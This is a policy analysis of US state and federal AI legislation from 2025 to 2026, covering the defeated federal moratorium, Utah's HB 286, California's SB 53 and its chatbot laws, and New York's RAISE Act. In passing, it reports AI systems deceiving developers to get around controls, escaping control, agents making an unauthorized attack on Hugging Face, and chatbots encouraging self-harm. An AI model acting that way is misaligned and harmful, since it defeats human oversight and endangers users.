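State officials from both parties objected early. In May, 40 state attorneys general wrote that the ban would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* later circulated that line. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states followed with their own letter. They included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. On June 27, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors complained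 that Congress was about to undo "all the work states have done to protect our citizens", according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). Whatever their views on AI, these officials were defending laws that they or their colleagues had passed, and their power to pass more.

Child safety groups had the most moving witnesses. Megan Garcia of Florida, who is suing a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, told senators in a letter that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". She blamed companies and wanted to keep state law and the courts available as remedies, but made no argument about federalism.

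Songwriters of North America made a narrower argument about property, saying that its members would lack adequate recourse when someone used AI to exploit their work or likeness. Its statement is one of many in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union objected on behalf of its 40,000 workers, whose port and warehouse jobs could be automated. Civil liberties groups worried about discrimination in housing, credit and hiring.

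Populists attacked the companies that would benefit from the moratorium. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged viewers of Bannon's show to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to the Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban on state AI laws*. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, described states as checks on what may be "the most powerful corporations in human history" in *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. Many of these conservatives already distrusted the companies over how social media had treated their speech during the pandemic and elections. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, combined this complaint with concern for children and working families.

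AI safety groups were also in the coalition, but they mostly used other groups' arguments. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the ban would freeze "common-sense laws that voters depend on". ARI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, both signed a letter from more than 130 organizations on June 30. The letter cited children's safety, artists' rights and the litigation that the burden test would cause, but did not mention catastrophe. Carson also said he was open to preempting a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework, a position that many of the coalition's defenders of states' rights would not have shared.

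Greene was one of the few prominent politicians who came close to the direct-risk frame. She wrote that nobody could know what AI would be able to do within a decade, and that tying states' hands was potentially dangerous. Mowshowitz (2025), who worries mainly about catastrophic risk, found in his detailed account, *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, that people hardly voiced that concern during the fight, though he presumed it had influence in the background.

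### The case for the moratorium

Supporters' main argument was the cost of complying with many different laws. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine "figuring out how to comply with 50 different sets of regulation". Thierer wrote of a patchwork of more than 1,000 AI-related laws, but most of these were bills. Reason gives nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 more under consideration. Even 100 laws with different definitions and deadlines are a burden, especially for small companies. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* relays the populist argument that a patchwork would favour the technology giants that the government was prosecuting as monopolists, since start-ups have less to spend on compliance. Few populists accepted this argument for the moratorium.

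The interstate commerce argument for the moratorium is that the strictest large state may end up setting the rule for all the others, because a developer cannot easily release one model in California and another in Nevada. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* warned conservatives that voting against the moratorium in the name of states' rights would empower Sacramento. Its examples were SB 1047, the frontier bill that California's governor had vetoed, and a New York bill awaiting the governor's signature, evidently the RAISE Act. Frontier provisions thus came up in this debate as something that supporters of the moratorium wanted to stop. Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, replied that plenty of other industries already deal with differing state and local rules.

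Supporters' third argument was competition with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the provision would let American companies build technology for the military "without interference from anti-innovation politicians". Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, also urged Republicans to keep it, partly on military grounds. As in the later federal talks, supporters used national security to argue for less regulation of American developers, but this time the argument failed to keep Republicans united. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation agreed that the country had to beat China but denied that this required blocking state AI laws.

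Supporters also argued that states could still protect their residents under the moratorium. The Center for Data Innovation's *Critics Were Wrong About the AI Moratorium* (2025) argued that technology-neutral laws already cover much of what people fear, such as discrimination or deceptive material in elections. This is a good argument for harms of that kind, but a weaker one for a chatbot that encourages a child to kill himself, because courts were only starting to work out how existing law applied to such cases. No technology-neutral law requires a developer to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

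### How close the fight was

Cruz voted to strike his own provision, so not all 99 votes came from opponents of the moratorium. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* (2025) quotes him telling the chamber that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Chilson's explanation is that Republican leaders saw they were losing and arranged a nearly unanimous vote to save face, which Mowshowitz finds credible. Senators who had been ready to support the moratorium on Monday had no reason to go on record for it on Tuesday. Tillis's vote is equally uninformative because, according to Mowshowitz, he was voting against every amendment on principle.

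The number of Republicans who had openly opposed the provision gives a better estimate of the margin. The party held 53 seats, so four defectors and a united Democratic side were enough to strike it. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels. Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) thanks four other Republicans: Blackburn, Collins, Roger Marshall and Lisa Murkowski. That makes seven, but some of them might have accepted the compromise. Cruz insisted that it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media and had no reason to back Cruz's account, also said that hours before the vote the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. The true margin was probably a handful of senators.

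Republican leaders also had a deadline, since Trump wanted the budget bill by July 4. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, suggests that the administration may have given up the moratorium to get the rest of the bill through, according to the Maxwell School's *Zhang weighs in on the AI moratorium defeat in MIT Technology Review article*. Greene had said she would vote against the final bill if the AI language stayed in, and the House had passed its version by a single vote. Trump never pressed publicly for the moratorium, although Cruz said the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". The moratorium's supporters might have held out longer if it had been in a separate bill with no deadline or tax cuts attached, but they would also have needed 60 votes.

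### What moved the opponents

The broadband penalty cannot explain the opposition of the attorneys general and the 260 legislators, because they objected to the earlier House version, which did not involve broadband money. The penalty may have added to the governors' anger, since it threatened their budgets, and it gave Cantwell an objection that rural Republicans could share. The compromise kept the penalty, so nobody found out how many objections would have disappeared without it.

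Federalism explains more of the vote. Officials who wanted strict AI laws and officials who wanted hardly any both opposed the moratorium on federalist grounds, and those grounds seem to have been reason enough for Rand Paul, who saw it as federal overreach. But federalism is of little use to advocates of frontier AI rules beyond defending state laws, because a senator who opposes the moratorium on the grounds that Washington should leave the states alone has the same reason to oppose a federal licensing scheme.

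The best evidence that child safety mattered is Cruz's behaviour. When he needed Blackburn's support, he offered exemptions for children and artists, which suggests that he considered these arguments the most dangerous to his side. The deal then collapsed because the exemptions seemed to offer little real protection. Yet Blackburn nearly always mentioned children and creators together, and her attack on "Big Tech" was populist. Bannon's allies claimed credit for changing her mind, but they had an interest in doing so. Thierer's account is more persuasive because he was on the losing side. He told the Associated Press that hostility to large technology firms among Republicans "was the differentiating factor". Child safety probably gave Blackburn her reason for objecting, while the populists probably made it harder for her to compromise.

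Blackburn's opening offer suggests that child safety concerns may not protect frontier rules. She was willing to accept a two-year pause if Congress exempted existing laws and those protecting children. California had not yet passed SB 53, so an exemption for existing laws would not have covered it. When she left the later deal, she said that Congress should not block the states until it had passed preemptive laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. Neither regulates frontier AI, so Congress could have met her condition without requiring anything of frontier developers.

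Blocking the moratorium was also easier than passing a law would have been. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," said Amba Kak in the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, adding that it was harder to say what people did want. A songwriter, a longshoreman and a Republican governor could all oppose the same clause for unrelated reasons. A bill requiring audits of AI developers would have to offer each of them something, or at least satisfy the longshoreman's union without losing the governor's support.

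The vote therefore has no score for reach. It imposed no duty on any developer but left states free to regulate frontier AI, as California and New York did later that year. Guthrie promised to keep working for preemption, and supporters tried again through the annual defence bill in December 2025 but failed again, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

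## Utah's HB 286: child protection and catastrophic risk in one bill

The moratorium's opponents could defend state AI laws without agreeing on what those laws should require. In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former Google employee, proposed a bill that combined the concerns of parents with those of AI safety groups. HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, would have required the largest developers to publish one plan for preventing catastrophes and another for protecting children. Utah's Republican legislature had already passed strict laws on social media and children, so the bill was a good test of whether concern for children could persuade conservatives to regulate frontier AI developers.

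### What the bill required

The version that a House committee approved, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), used the same thresholds as California's SB 53. Coverage began at 10^26 training operations, and the heaviest duties began at $500 million in yearly revenue.

These large developers had to write, publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. The bill defined a catastrophe as a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or destroyed more than $1 billion of property. An incident counted only if the model contributed to it by helping with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The plan had to explain how the developer set its danger thresholds, used outside assessors, guarded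 its model weights and managed the risks of models it used only internally.

The bill required large developers to have a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The plan had to address chatbot behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, that would be considered to have intentionally or recklessly caused a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress if a human had done the same.

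The bill required developers to publish summaries of their child safety assessments before putting a new model into such a chatbot. It also required them to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk before releasing a frontier model.

Child safety and catastrophic risk also shared a reporting system, which kept SB 53's deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency. Large developers had to report safety incidents of both kinds, such as a chatbot injuring a child or the theft of a model's weights. Ordinary reports went to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and emergency reports went to the police or another public safety agency. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Employees who reported dangers could sue a company that punished them for it, and a court could order their reinstatement with double back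 pay. Whistleblower protection was the bill's strongest frontier provision, the third of the five steps in the ranking. The bill did not require an independent audit or let the state block a model's release.

The thresholds suit the bill's catastrophic-risk provisions much better than its child-protection provisions. A small company with a companion chatbot popular among teenagers would have had no duties under HB 286, however harmful the product. Fiefia had a separate bill for such products, HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act.

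### The case for one bill

Some child safety advocates already wanted checks similar to those sought by people concerned about frontier AI risks. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compared AI models to car seats. Manufacturers have to test a new car seat and cannot sell it if the child would fly out in a crash. Weiss's organization had lobbied for a California bill that originally required a safety audit of AI products for children. He thought broad testing for harmful behaviour could also catch risks such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and technology at the London School of Economics, prefers regulating product design to waiting for particular harms, because design rules also cover risks nobody has thought of yet.

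The car seat comparison is limited because testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm will not show whether the model can help design a pathogen. Child safety and catastrophic risk can share outside evaluators, a publication rule and an office that receives incident reports, but each needs its own test. HB 286 dealt with this by requiring separate assessments.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, worried in the same article about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". A ban on emotionally manipulative chatbots for minors, for instance, does little for adults and even less against wider dangers. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing, with risks to children handled within that framework. His objection is therefore mainly to narrow child safety laws. HB 286 was close to the structure he wanted, except that it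 was a state bill and did not require audits.

### From committee approval to the White House memo

According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), Fiefia said the bill was inspired by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The House committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, with two members absent. On February 5, House leaders cancelled a floor vote because of what Deseret News (2026) called unresolved questions.

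A week later the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no reasons. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and that one had told him no change would satisfy them.

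Supporters of the bill rented digital billboards in Salt Lake City telling David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, to stay away. Jennie DeSerio, whose son killed himself after TikTok showed him videos about suicide, joined eight other parents in asking Utah's leaders to reconsider. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, as the law firm Mintz reported in *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). That day the House sent HB 286 back to its Rules Committee, and when the session ended on March 6, it filed the bill with those that had not passed.

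Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but the list of actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that it never left the House.

Fiefia blames the White House for the cancelled House vote. The timing mostly supports him, since the private pressure seems to have begun a few days before House leaders cancelled it. But Utah's Republican leaders had their own objections. Cullimore had sponsored most of the state's earlier AI laws, which regulated particular uses, such as mental health chatbots. He thought the state should protect children by regulating how AI is used instead of the underlying technology. Leaders with that view might have stopped HB 286 without a memo, though perhaps not so soon after a unanimous committee vote.

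### Which half the White House opposed

The memo did not distinguish between the two halves of the bill. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had exempted child safety, and Sacks had promised not to push back on "kid safety". Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* accused Sacks of breaking his word, pointing out that the child protection plan was the main difference between HB 286 and SB 53. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), a White House official said the administration had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not discuss the memo specifically.

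Comments from Utah's legislative leaders suggest that the White House objected to the bill's frontier AI provisions. Mike McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said that the White House had raised national security concerns, though he did not explain them when asked. Mike Schultz, the House speaker, said he understood the administration's concerns about states writing rules that touched on national security. He later told Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids".

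Better evidence comes from Tennessee and Nebraska, where Republicans had introduced similar combined bills. On April 7 Ken Yager, the Tennessee bill's sponsor, told a committee that he had amended it at the White House's suggestion after a phone call that morning. "It does not regulate an entity simply because they are a frontier developer," he said, according to Axios. "Only chatbots." The Nebraska bill was also narrowed to cover only chatbots after White House officials contacted lawmakers there.

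| Bill | Subject | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Children and frontier risks | Approved 8–0 in committee, no floor vote |
| Utah HB 438 | Companion chatbots | Passed the House 68–1, failed in the Senate 12–15 |
| Tennessee SB 2171 and HB 1898 | Both, then chatbots only | House version passed 94–0 after the cut, Senate version died |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Both, then chatbots only | Postponed indefinitely |
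| Nebraska LB 525 | Chatbot rules added to another bill | Passed 49–0 and signed |

The administration evidently found the chatbot duties easier to accept than the frontier ones. It is less clear why officials did not propose the same cut to Fiefia. The cut may have been unnecessary because another Utah bill, HB 438, already dealt only with chatbots. Or protests from Republican legislators may have later led the White House to ask for amendments instead of demanding that sponsors abandon their bills.

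Some opponents also objected to the child safety provisions. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that the Tennessee bill's child safety duties burdened lawful conversations with chatbots. In a Deseret News opinion piece, critics of the Utah bill complained about treating models as child safety risks "before they see the light of day". They were objecting to pre-deployment duties in general, and adding child protections to the bill did not address that objection.

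### Did the child protection plan gain votes?

Nobody voted on a version of HB 286 without the child protection plan, so the plan's effect on votes is unknown, but it did attract supporters. The Utah PTA backed the bill and gave only reasons related to children. In Nebraska, the witnesses for the combined bill included the state's Catholic conference, the Nebraska Family Alliance, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Secure AI Project, an AI safety group. The Nebraska Legislature's committee record lists no opponents. A bill only about model weights and loss of control would probably not have attracted most of those groups.

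Public support for the bill's catastrophic-risk provisions, however, may not have depended on its child-protection provisions. In a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that defended HB 286, more than 70 percent of Utah voters wanted major penalties for AI companies in crisis scenarios that included giving terrorists bomb-making instructions and interfering with the power grid, as well as persuading a teenager to commit suicide.

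Talking about children also invited the objection that supervision is a parent's job, an objection that does not apply to biological weapons. In a survey by the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, 80 percent of the state's voters held parents primarily responsible for monitoring a child's use of AI, while 8 percent chose technology companies and 3 percent the state government. Even so, 87 percent favoured at least some regulation of AI businesses. But the objection let critics turn a discussion of what developers should disclose into one about parenting.

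HB 438, the chatbot bill, did more to weaken the argument for combining the subjects. Five days after the memo, Schultz called it "the bill we're going to move forward with for sure", and on February 20 the House passed it 68–1. The bill let House members support child safety without defying the White House on frontier models. The Senate rejected it on March 5, three votes short of passage. Utah ended the session without either law. HB 438's defeat shows that even a popular child safety bill without frontier duties could fail there.

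### The charge of a hidden agenda

Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, which is hostile and openly partisan, claims that left-wing activists used children to bring AI regulation into Republican states. It calls the child safety language in HB 286 "mere window dressing" and traces the campaign to organizations funded by effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors support much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. According to the article, the advocacy group Encode AI gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 five days before he introduced the bill. It also says the Secure AI Project hired a former Utah House speaker to lobby for the bill and commissioned favourable polling.

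Fiefia publicly presented the bill as serving both aims from the start. In his announcement, published in Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, he said it would guard against the most severe risks from advanced AI and that AI experts and child safety groups had helped write it. In committee, he summarized the bill as asking companies to "tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe", and then asking the same for the public (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). He also cited suspected Chinese operators' use of Anthropic's Claude for cyberattacks.

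This makes the accusation of smuggling hard to defend. The timing of the donation proves little, since a group that wanted such a law would have reason to support a legislator who already agreed with it. The critics have a better point about the bill's coverage, because 10^26 training operations is a strange way to decide which chatbots endanger children. Advocates who combine the two subjects could weaken this criticism by covering every large chatbot provider in the child safety chapter and keeping the compute threshold for the chapter on catastrophic risk. The Nebraska bill came closer to this by placing duties on large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers.

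### Fiefia's election and Cox's appeal

On June 23 Fiefia beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he is now a senator-elect. His win shows that a Republican could defy Trump's advisers on frontier AI and still win a primary comfortably. AI was a central theme of his campaign, but the result does not show how many people voted on that issue, or whether those who did cared more about chatbots or catastrophic risk. He may bring HB 286 back in 2027, although the FRONTIER Act in Congress would block the state bill's core duties on developers while leaving state rules for minors in place.

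Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, also moved closer to the bill's position on frontier models. In February he had defended state regulation by distinguishing the contest with China from companies "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". On September 14 he called on Congress to set rules for developing advanced models, including mandatory incident reports, protection for employees who raise concerns and independent evaluations, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. HB 286 had included the first two. Cox now cited the need to keep humans in control and AI agents' unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He also wanted to stop sales of key components to China. The summer's security incidents seem to have influenced his support for frontier rules more than child safety did.

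## California and New York: separate laws for chatbots and for frontier models

California's legislators addressed the same two subjects as Utah's HB 286, but in separate bills. On frontier models, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. On children and chatbots, he vetoed a strict bill in October 2025 and signed its successor in September 2026. Within each pair, the governor and the frame stayed the same while the contents changed, so California is a good case for judging how much the frame mattered.

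### SB 1047 and the expert report

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model and to keep the ability to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. The bill would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee developers. The ban puts SB 1047 near the top of the five-step ranking.

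Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then convened a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025.

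The panel strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this may have encouraged Wiener to try again. He already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added requirements for safety plans and incident reports to carry out the panel's recommendations. It would have been awkward for Newsom to veto the advice of his own experts, and Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) notes that Wiener tailored the bill to win the governor's support.

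### What SB 53 lost on the way

The Assembly's privacy committee at first strengthened SB 53. Its July amendments added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. By September the bill no longer included the audits or many of its other provisions.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 after the July amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
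| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer says whether it has one | No duty |
| Release of a very dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Developer explains its decision | Developer publishes a summary of the risks |
| New supervisory agency | Yes | No | No |

In its second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the other concessions to opponents. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. For models used only internally, developers would send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments instead of publishing the assessments. One change widened the bill by defining a catastrophe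 as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, instead of more than 100 deaths.

These concessions did not win everyone's support. The Senate had passed the early version, which did not include the safety plans, 37–0. Its final vote in September was 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The safety plan, which the act calls a frontier AI framework, covers much the same subjects as the catastrophic-risk plan in Utah's later bill. A large developer must review its plan every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

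When a developer releases a frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Developers below the revenue threshold need to include only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. But the act sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer could publish alarming test results and release the model the same day if its plan allowed it.

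The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" more narrowly than the term suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, even if the only damage is to property. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

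Only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and the fine is up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company above the revenue threshold. The fine applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but not face the fine.

SB 53's strongest provision is its whistleblower protection, the third step in the ranking. An employee can tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If the employer retaliates, the employee only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal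 reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without those duties who noticed a danger while training the model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Catastrophe and transparency as the argument

In SB 53's findings, the legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as the dangers, which is the direct-risk frame. Supporters did not present the bill as a measure for children or against foreign rivals, and the enacted text never mentions children.

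Supporters described the remedy in terms of transparency. According to the findings, publishing safety information helps accountability, competition and public trust, and the major developers already do so voluntarily but inconsistently. The committee called the bill "very light-touch". The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) summarized the act under headings such as safety and accountability. In his signing statement, Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

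This combination attracted a broad coalition. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labour organizations and Anthropic supported it, as did Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, although the bill had no provisions specifically for children. Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. CalMatters (2025) reports complaints that the bill focuses too narrowly on catastrophe, with a definition of catastrophic risk that excludes environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination.

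SB 1047 had the same author, and its supporters made the same argument about catastrophe, but it failed. The main differences in 2025 were that the duties were much weaker and the governor's own panel had endorsed the approach. A bill could therefore pass in California with a direct-risk argument, but that argument was not enough by itself.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York went through the same process in a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it.

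The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced a test based on computing spending with SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. The amended law largely matches California's, requiring a published safety plan and incident reports, but it lacks the whistleblower protection. New York is stricter on a few points. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect in January 2027.

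Copying California probably made the act easier to sign, because developers who already had to comply with SB 53 would face few new costs. Illinois later used the same base for a stronger bill, adding its audit requirement. That bill passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### SB 243 and the veto of AB 1064

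In the same session as SB 53, California's legislature passed two competing bills on companion chatbots, AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The term can cover ChatGPT and Gemini as well as specialised products such as Replika.

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, wrote the milder bill, SB 243. It requires companies to have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

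Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064* (2025) describes the April 2025 version, which was modeled on Europe's AI Act. A nine-member state board would have sorted AI products for children into four risk levels. Developers of high-risk products would have had to assess them before and after release, and independent auditors would have examined all covered products from July 2028. The board would have published audit summaries in a public registry.

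Many of these provisions were close to what advocates of frontier rules want, but the version of May 23 had neither the board nor the audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064* (2025). That version consisted mainly of prohibitions, with whistleblower protection and a right for injured children to sue. The Assembly passed the bill 59–12 on June 2. On September 5 the Senate narrowed it again, removing the whistleblower protection and limiting it to companion chatbots, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064*. Legislators gave no clear public reason for dropping the audits. The cost of the new board may have been one reason, since a prohibition needs no new agency.

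The final bill barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or taking part in sexual exchanges, as Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports. This test is demanding because a language model's developer can make harmful answers rare but can hardly guarantee that no conversation will produce one. The bill kept this ban but dropped the assessments and audits that a company might have used to show that its product was safe enough.

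Industry groups focused on this weakness. NetChoice's *One Big Beautiful Veto Request Letter* (2025) argued that the harms were so vaguely defined that companies would stop making products for children, including useful ones for education and mental health. It also predicted a constitutional challenge to a clause on chatbots that "prioritize factual accuracy". According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics said the clause would leave companies and regulators to decide what was true.

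A coalition led by the CCIA (2025), another technology trade association, estimated that California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. It took forecasts that AI would raise GDP by 1 to 15 percent, applied them to the state's revenue of about $266 billion, and assumed that the state would miss the whole gain, which a law on children's chatbots is very unlikely to cause.

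Newsom agreed with the more serious of these objections when he vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025. He wrote in his veto message that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that adolescents had to learn how to use AI safely. He called the chatbot behaviour that the bill addressed abhorrent and promised to work on a new bill the next year.

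Newsom signed SB 243 the same day, as part of what his office presented as a package to protect children online (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Having a second child safety bill to sign helps explain how he could veto one with such a popular cause, because he did not have to choose, at least in public, between the companies and children's safety. LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* reports that child advocates considered the vetoed bill the better one. A popular argument for regulation makes it politically risky for a governor to do nothing, but it gives him much less reason to choose the stricter of two bills.

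### The ballot measure and Adam's Law

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children, with rules on age checks, risk assessments, content, privacy and audits. In March, a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy organizations published an open letter against OpenAI "writing its own regulations". Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes" and limits on enforcement. The sponsors halted the campaign, and legislators based new bills on the measure's framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

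The main result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan, who had written rival bills in 2025, wrote it with Buffy Wicks, another Democratic member of the Assembly. Trade associations still wanted amendments, but the bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, and Newsom signed it in September 2026.

Adam's Law restored much of what AB 1064 had lost. According to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, companies must assess the risks of a companion chatbot before releasing a new or substantially modified version. They must also undergo independent audits, and the attorney general receives the findings. Parents control the default settings, and families can sue over some violations.

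Adam's Law differed from AB 1064 most in its legal test. A company is now liable if it fails to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, so a careful company can comply even if its chatbot sometimes produces them. This change directly answered the objection in Newsom's veto message. Adam's Law was still more demanding in other respects, since it required audits and the final version of AB 1064 did not. In 2026, New York's legislature also passed a separate chatbot bill, which built on AB 1064's language.

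### Audits for chatbots, an invitation for frontier developers

Lau and colleagues report that Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety in September 2026. One bars platforms from giving users under 16 features such as autoplay and personalized feeds. Another puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys, according to DanvilleSanRamon. Newsom also signed a law against leaving firing and discipline decisions to AI alone, but vetoed several bills that unions supported, including one that would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI.

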